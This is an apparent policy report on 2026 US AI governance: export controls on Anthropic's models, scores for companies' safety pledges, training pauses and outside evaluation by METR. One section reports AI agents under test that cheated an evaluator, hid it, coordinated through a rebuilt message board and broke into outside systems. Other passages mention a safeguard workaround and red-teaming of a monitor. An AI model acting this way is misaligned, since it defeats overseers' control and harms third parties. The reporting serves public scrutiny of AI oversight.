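The two sides disagreed about what had prompted this. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the method had revealed only minor, known weaknesses that rival models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the account of Trump's adviser David Sacks, who said a trusted partner of both the government and the company had shown that the workaround gave access to something like a working cyberweapon. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

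Talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department led to a partial restoration of access on 26 June. Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in return Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

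### The law behind the letter

Lutnick's directive was an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The bureau had used them fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A letter is much quicker than a public rule, on which the public can normally comment.

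Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says the risk described in the letter has some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the bureau had never used a rule about a few countries to restrict all foreigners.

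It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. A customer who sends a question to Fable gets an answer but not the model's weights. The bureau told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the bureau's authority to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that authority.

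Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares Fable to compiled software, the machine-readable form of a program. Companies may share that form with foreigners in the United States, even though a determined engineer could reconstruct the original code from it. The government could reply that rivals copy models through distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to a vast number of questions. Rozenshtein suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon, but the letter restricted whole models and did not mention particular answers. He considered the letter's legal basis plausible on its face, which he did not say of the Pentagon's designation.

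Anthropic had no published standard to meet and few ways to appeal. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had assessed the risk itself. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to approve these letters.

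Export rules generally let a company ask the head of the bureau to reconsider a decision. In this case the head was Kessler, who would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own superior. Anthropic could also have sued, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Judicial review of agency action*, the government may show a judge classified evidence that the company never sees.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. The company dropped its case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so no court has decided whether the directive was legal.

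### Customers the government approved

OpenAI avoided a letter of this kind by agreeing when two White House offices asked it in late June to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. About 20 companies got access at first, all with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and they gave feedback, but nobody outside knew what made a customer acceptable.

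OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, and its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's best models off the market. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order, which makes a government request harder to refuse.

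Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, thinks the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. He complains that it has no consistent rules and no firm limits on the state's power (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Ball opposes almost all regulation of technology but makes an exception for managing catastrophic risks from AI. His own plan for private overseers would let developers choose whether to opt in.

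### Abuse of power or absence of law

People who distrust the state can read these events as a warning against giving it more power over AI. The government tried twice within four months to cut one company off from its customers, and a federal judge found that the first attempt was retaliation. Hegseth publicly celebrated the second. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities. Both times, officials used laws meant for saboteurs and foreign armies. The formal licensing bills now in Congress would give future officials a power designed for AI, and voters cannot know who those officials will be.

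Others blame the lack of a proper law. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, argued that the June episode strengthened the case for Congress to pass a framework for AI. Rozenshtein agrees, and wants the framework to include meaningful standards and a defined process. Just Security points out that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except to send private letters to individual companies. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but said it should act through a fair process based on technical facts.

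A good law would have helped most in June, because experts could have tested the central question of whether the workaround gave attackers something they couldn't get from other models. With written findings and a few days to reply, Anthropic could have contested the evidence before hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product.

The Pentagon's case is less encouraging, because the Pentagon had two laws to follow and broke at least one. The defence law gave Anthropic some protection, since Lin's provisional order arrived within a month, but the other law gave it none. Judges often defer to officials on national security, and a new law that let an official block any model with an "unacceptable" risk could leave developers in much the same position.

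Still, events in 2026 suggest that a state without a licensing law won't necessarily leave developers alone. The United States had no such law on 12 June, and its president had disclaimed any intention of creating one ten days earlier, but the government switched off two frontier models anyway. This supports the critics' claim that officials will misuse power over AI, but not the hope that officials will lack that power if Congress does nothing.

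Howard's remedy offers protection from the state that a law cannot match, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. By contrast, the government could shut Fable down because it ran on Anthropic's servers. Open weights protect criminals just as well as citizens who fear the state. Leicht thinks governments will not tolerate this for long and expects them to pressure the companies that host such models.

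### Limits on the power to block

Several proposals would let officials act quickly when they must, but control how they do it. One is to publish the criteria. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could add a temporary entry to its public list of controlled exports, describing the technical features that worry it, so that every developer would know when it needed a licence. The NSA's threshold, by contrast, is classified. Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass a known test and attackers could learn from the results. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the standard, the reasons for a decision and what the developer must fix.

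Courts could review each decision more quickly. Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a hearing before it lost its business, because the officials had not shown that the matter was too urgent for one. For real emergencies, a law could let an order take effect at once but expire within days unless a judge confirmed it. Automatic review would matter because developers may not ask for it. Anthropic negotiated over the June directive and left a customer to sue. Any company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has good reason to do the same.

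Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters rather than rules that apply to everyone. Leicht wants Congress to pass even a minimal law soon. He fears that if Congress waits for a disaster, it will panic and hand the president more power, as he thinks it did with the PATRIOT Act after the September 2001 attacks.

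Leicht would also divide the work among more bodies. Once intelligence agencies classify the important information, they can argue that only they know enough to make the decisions. He therefore wants civilian agencies such as CAISI to stay involved and outside evaluators to become better than the NSA at testing models.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It helps decide which models are dangerous, and Anthropic's engineers reportedly help it use Mythos against foreign adversaries. Suppose the developer from the earlier example gives the government early access to its unreleased model in April. For up to 30 days, the company and the state could be the model's only users. An export letter could then stop the company's foreign staff, possibly including safety researchers it needs, from using the model. American staff could still let the model launch training runs in May, and an agency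 that wanted a better hacking tool might welcome that.

### Rules for the government's own AI

A government that relies on one AI company gives that company leverage, and may struggle if the product fails. In May the White House was preparing a memo urging agencies to use several suppliers, which Mowshowitz welcomed. But having several suppliers also makes it easier to replace one that objects. Hegseth made this point when he told Anthropic that its rivals had never raised such concerns. According to Chatham House, under a national security directive of 5 June, agencies must end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. If agencies follow it, company terms will no longer restrain the state, and any limits will have to come from law.

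Existing law leaves large gaps. Forethought notes that American autonomous weapons are governed by a Pentagon directive, which the department could rescind at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the armed forces. Forethought suggests that Congress limit how much autonomous force any one person can command, require several people to authorise certain actions, and restrict where the weapons can operate. It also wants surveillance law updated to account for what AI can do, for example by stopping agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need legal authority to collect.

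Another proposal is to train government AI systems to follow the law as well as their instructions. An AI clerk would then refuse an order to delete records that a court had demanded, as a conscientious human clerk might. Somebody would have to decide which laws the system must know and how sure it must be that an order is illegal before refusing it. This training also would not stop a system from carrying out orders that are lawful but dangerous. Anthropic kept its limit on surveillance because it believed that existing law did not account for what AI could do, and a system that followed only existing law could still assist with surveillance that the law fails to address.

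AI could make some oversight easier, because a government can log everything an AI system does but can't record a soldier's doubts. Forethought wants the law to require such logs and treat them as federal records. Other software could then flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee, even in secret programmes. Forethought would also give Congress's auditors more capacity to examine military and intelligence systems, and let whistleblowers from those programmes speak to Congress. It admits that some of these rules might slow the government's adoption of AI while foreign rivals press ahead, so it prefers safeguards that do little to reduce capability.

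## Whether developers restrain themselves without law

Someone who trusts neither regulators nor presidents with power over AI might hope that developers will restrain themselves. The White House Accord depends on such restraint because it has no penalties. By the time six companies signed it, leading developers had been making safety promises to governments for three years, long enough to ask how much they promised, whether they kept their promises, and whether anyone was safer as a result.

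### Scoring the promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them. The companies agreed, for example, to test models before release with some help from independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies signed over the following year.

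*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues. On average, the companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13%.

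Scores varied widely by commitment. Eleven of the 16 companies got no points for protecting model weights, and the average score was 17%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average for watermarking was 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they passed automatically.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. For instance, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would probably have done that anyway to attract customers.

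At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for severe risks, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. Eight of the 20 had not published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that did exist on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't just reflect an impossible standard. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most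 used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

Stelling and colleagues graded what the documents promised but did not check whether companies kept those promises. Checking would be hard even with good access, because vague commitments leave the reviewer to decide what compliance means, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out.

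The newest and broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators, including test results and past accidents as well as written policies. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts gave the grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

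The institute could not verify what companies said about themselves and had to assume that official reports were true. It also campaigns for binding rules, so a reader might suspect it of grading harshly, although the outside experts assigned the grades.

| Study | What it graded | Companies | Highest | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments | 16 | OpenAI, 83% | 50% | Apple, 13% |
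| Stelling and colleagues | Content of written safety frameworks | 12 | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety policies and practices | 9 | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 | 0.88 | Mistral, 0.33 |

Each study used a different test, so the falling scores don't show that companies got worse. All three give higher scores to companies that publish a lot, so it is hard to tell a careless company from a secretive one.

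### Pledges that weakened

The leading developers have retreated from their most demanding promise, which was to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned such pledges. Anthropic used to commit itself to a pause but now promises only to consider one, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had created a durable replacement.

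Stelling and colleagues noted in 2025 that several companies measured the risk of their models relative to their competitors' models. If each company may accept as much risk as its competitors do, one company's lapse lowers the standard for all of them.

The retreat can reasonably be defended. A company that stops while others carry on may not make anyone safer, and a conditional promise that it will keep is better than an absolute one that it will break. California's SB 53 may also have encouraged softer wording, since a developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own framework, though the law probably encouraged some companies to write fuller frameworks too. Since it took effect in January 2026, nobody has been able to observe how the leading developers behave without any law.

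Some policies have improved. Google DeepMind's framework now covers misalignment and internal deployment, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that the company met one of its January 2027 goals almost three months early, in October 2026. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its filters on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic set the goal and reported the result itself, but the goal was specific enough that the company could have missed it.

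### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Safety frameworks are supposed to matter most when a company reaches one of its own thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research. The company reaches it if AI could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. Anthropic meets the second condition if it expects this doubling, even if it has not yet observed it.

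*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traced how Anthropic's statements changed in its filings before it sold shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones.

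Anthropic deserves some credit for acting on a forecast. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would respond late. Anthropic had also been close to the threshold for months. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and the testing organisation METR calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures. However, the filing does not name the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects. The public learned about the decision from this filing, which securities law required, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

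At this threshold, the policy calls for better records of critical development work, AI systems that monitor people and other AI systems for suspicious behaviour, more security research, and systematic tests of alignment. These plans would make Anthropic's research easier to supervise but wouldn't necessarily slow it down. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

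### What Anthropic held back

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and he said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

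No law required any of this. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, following a record sale that Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, put at $81 billion. Parekh notes that the shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not think the delay would cost the company much.

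Forecasters don't think postponing the training run will gain the world much time either. In the AI Futures Project's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. Staff can test ideas on smaller models in December and use the results in January.

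Anthropic's 14-day wait could matter more, because every new frontier model must go through it before helping to build the next. Lifland's group estimated that the wait would delay white-collar automation by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay would be short because researchers would spend the wait using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates agree partly because they come from the same underlying forecasting model, so an error in it would affect both.

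Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk; 37 days is about a tenth of the shorter period. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 km/h when it needs to stop the car.

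A six-week delay may be more valuable than it sounds, because it is long enough to fix real security weaknesses, and theft of the weights would undo many other precautions. The pause on releases is an odd restraint for people who worry mainly about concentration of power, because it leaves Anthropic as the only user of its newest models.

### Tests that reached other people's computers

The 2026 incidents in which models under test entered outside systems are the clearest evidence of self-restraint failing. The most serious was OpenAI's. Engineers there saw some unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, Rosenbacke and colleagues report. Meanwhile, AI agents in separate tests had communicated with one another, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. When OpenAI wiped the message board they were using and restarted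 the tests, the agents built a new one within days. By the time OpenAI understood what was happening, they had compromised parts of its own systems and Hugging Face's.

OpenAI took about two months after the first sign of trouble to understand it properly, and its victim noticed the break-in before OpenAI did.

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the working systems of real organisations. No one had ordered Anthropic to look for these cases or publish them, but it looked only after a rival's accident and had apparently not known of the break-ins until then. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini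 had hacked three.

These incidents show that good intentions weren't enough to contain the models, but they don't prove that any company was indifferent to safety. The companies were testing for dangerous abilities, as they had promised governments, and a developer that ran no such tests would have had no such accidents. A UN scientific panel examined OpenAI's incident and concluded that stopping it gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

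The public record probably leaves out a lot. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about three times as many losses of control as it had made public. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that details about AI and its risks come mainly from the companies. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that even when Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

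Secrecy also makes comparisons between developers unfair. A company that searches its records and publishes four break-ins looks worse than one that never searches. So nobody can tell from a count of known incidents which developer is the most careful, and a year without known incidents at one company might mean good containment or poor detection.

### Employees who want outside help

AI companies' employees see more of AI development than the public does, and many doubt that their employers can restrain themselves without outside help. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, more than 1,100 staff at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They could have asked only their managers to slow down, so the request suggests they thought managers couldn't or wouldn't.

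In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said the companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, stayed, but he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

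People who resign in public are not a random sample of employees, and Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that nobody can test. Still, he and Coxon agreed that the danger was serious, even though they disagreed about whether to stay.

Whether employees who prioritize safety stay or leave affects how much restraint a company can exercise. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that they should leave. Departures can embarrass a company and make it harder to recruit, but they also remove the people who are most likely to object to the next risky decision and who might report it to the state under SB 53.

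### Why nobody wants to go first

Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 the heads of the largest developers said AI was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Sam Altman agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow the pace, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis said the direction was right.

Economists call this kind of situation a collective-action problem. The table shows a simple version with two companies, each of which can slow down or race. Higher numbers are better for the company concerned. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

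| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 if it slows too, but 4 if it races and takes B's customers. If B races, A gets nothing if it slows and 1 if it races. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though both would have preferred to slow down and get 3 each.

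A penalty can change the result. If a law took 2 points from any company that raced, A would get 2 instead of 3 by racing against a slow rival, and minus 1 instead of 0 by racing against a fast one. Each company would then slow down out of self-interest. The penalty has to be larger than the gain from racing, which is 1 point in this example but could be billions of dollars for a real developer.

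Developers' existing spending commitments make it harder for them to slow down. Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Many of these agreements run for years, and the company needs revenue to pay for them.

The public calls for a pause also follow the pattern in the table. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support slowing or pausing under some conditions. The Future of Life Institute found that every such offer depends on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify. No company has offered to slow or pause first, and the proposals leave out what would trigger a pause and who would decide when it ended.

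Anthropic postponed a training run, so the table is too pessimistic if taken literally to mean that no company will ever slow down. But if the forecasters are right, the postponement set Anthropic back only a few days. A company can restrain itself alone when doing so delays it only slightly. The leading companies have withdrawn their promises to make larger sacrifices, such as stopping at a danger threshold whatever competitors do.

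Amodei has a more hopeful theory, called a race to the top. He writes in his November essay that many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the table, this would add points for slowing down, and if a careful company gained 2 points from good staff and loyal customers, slowing down would be the better choice whatever its rival did.

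Setting an example has probably worked for some practices. Developers published safety frameworks before any law required them, and in September OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But a developer's example can also lower standards. One of the index's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and argues that society should stop entrusting him with so much power. Karpf accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and sees it as a reason for regulation.

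The table also assumes that winning the race is good for the winner. An executive who believed that a rushed superintelligence might kill everyone would value victory at less than 4 points. Suppose it is worth only 2. A would then prefer to slow down if B did the same, because 3 is more than 2, but it would still race if B raced. Each company would slow down without the threat of a penalty if it were confident that the other had too, but at present it would have to take its competitor's word for that. In his September essay, Amodei similarly calls evaluators inside each company the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

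## Whether outsiders can see and judge what developers do

To confirm that a company has slowed down, an evaluator must find out how good its newest models are and what staff use them for. An official deciding whether to block a model and a judge deciding whether a developer was careless need much the same information. All three need to know what a model can do, how it behaves outside tests, what permissions it has and whether the safeguards around it work, while someone can still act on that knowledge. Pessimists doubt that outsiders can learn all this, because developers hold the evidence and employ most of the experts, and the science of testing AI is young.

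### Levels of access

Most outside assessments use only public information and products that anyone can try, according to Brundage and colleagues. An evaluator can learn more at each deeper level in the table.

| Access to | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Faults in products on sale | Unreleased models, and abilities hidden by filters |
| Pre-release model | Dangerous abilities, before the public gets them | Months of earlier use inside the company |
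| Internal model | What the company's best system can do | Who uses it, and with what permissions |
| Training records | How the company shaped the model, and how fast its research is moving | Whether managers follow their own rules |
| Staff and logs | Permissions, overridden warnings, actual use | Anything nobody recorded or understood |

Outsiders can make important discoveries without special access, but these often come late. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter note in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that independent researchers found that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May 2026. The discovery came months after the attack.

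An evaluator with access to a model before its release can look for dangerous abilities in time to warn the developer. But the developer's staff may have a more capable system than the one under test. An AI agent combines a model with other software, called a harness, and a good harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, made this point in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that other researchers may need a model's weights to repeat a test.

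Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an outside testing organisation, examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This access included the models' raw "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out as it works on a problem.

An evaluator needs training records to check for some dangers, such as a hidden loyalty or a model that has practised on the test questions. Access to staff and logs shows how the company behaves. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI attacking the system that monitors its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities that nobody could have found by questioning a finished model. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hadn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models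 About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Suppose an evaluator is examining the hypothetical developer that finished a model in January and kept it in house. By testing the model in January, the evaluator could learn how well it writes code. But the evaluator would need staff or logs to learn that the model gained permission in early May to launch training runs, and logs are useful only if someone can understand them.

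Deep access also makes an evaluator a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data. It believes they got nothing sensitive. A thief who broke into an evaluator with access to several developers might get secrets from all of them.

### Pay, appointment and the right to publish

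An evaluator with good access can still be too dependent on the company to criticise it. Miranda Bogen argues in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025) that every kind of assessment involves a trade-off between access and credibility. A company's own reviewers can see a great deal but answer to its managers, while a hostile outsider is more believable but may see only the public product.

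Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The evaluator METR is funded by donations and takes no fee from Anthropic, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that tokens are worth money and that some of METR's funding came indirectly from a grant-maker whose main funders invest in Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw.

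Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner. Some of the bills described earlier would have the state place evaluators in companies, but under the White House Accord each company hires its own. Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on the history of financial auditing to argue for audits that the government requires and oversees, with professional auditors following established standards. Under this system a company might still pay for the audit, but it couldn't avoid one by dismissing the auditor.

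METR largely has only one of these protections, the right to publish. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. But Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information in categories agreed in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR may tell readers that it made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much as possible. Cotra thinks readers should have to trust an evaluator's honesty but not its judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell rigorous evaluators from those friendly to developers. Developers can also learn from one another's safety work, which is hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. However,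 some of the best evidence would help a competitor or an attacker if published.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tested this in practice by assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, contributing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny reports that they interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw forecasts for a future model, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

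METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

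Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. Access to unreleased internal models makes that much harder to believe.

But when METR included models from all developers in its calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look too large, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement very uncertain. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

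Readers can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. California's SB 27 would require developers to publish similar figures every month.

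METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR used the same access to review Anthropic's August risk report, which had told the public that the acceleration was below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said they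 might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research.

METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic twice in a year, so its reviews are more than a formality, whatever its social ties. But it could neither publish its best evidence nor require Anthropic to act on it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which could give the full evidence to people with more power to act.

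The assessment was also slow compared with how quickly its subject was changing. If METR had started in early May, when the hypothetical developer widened its model's permissions, it would have finished in the second half of July, after the model had begun directing other AI systems.

### When tests become less reliable

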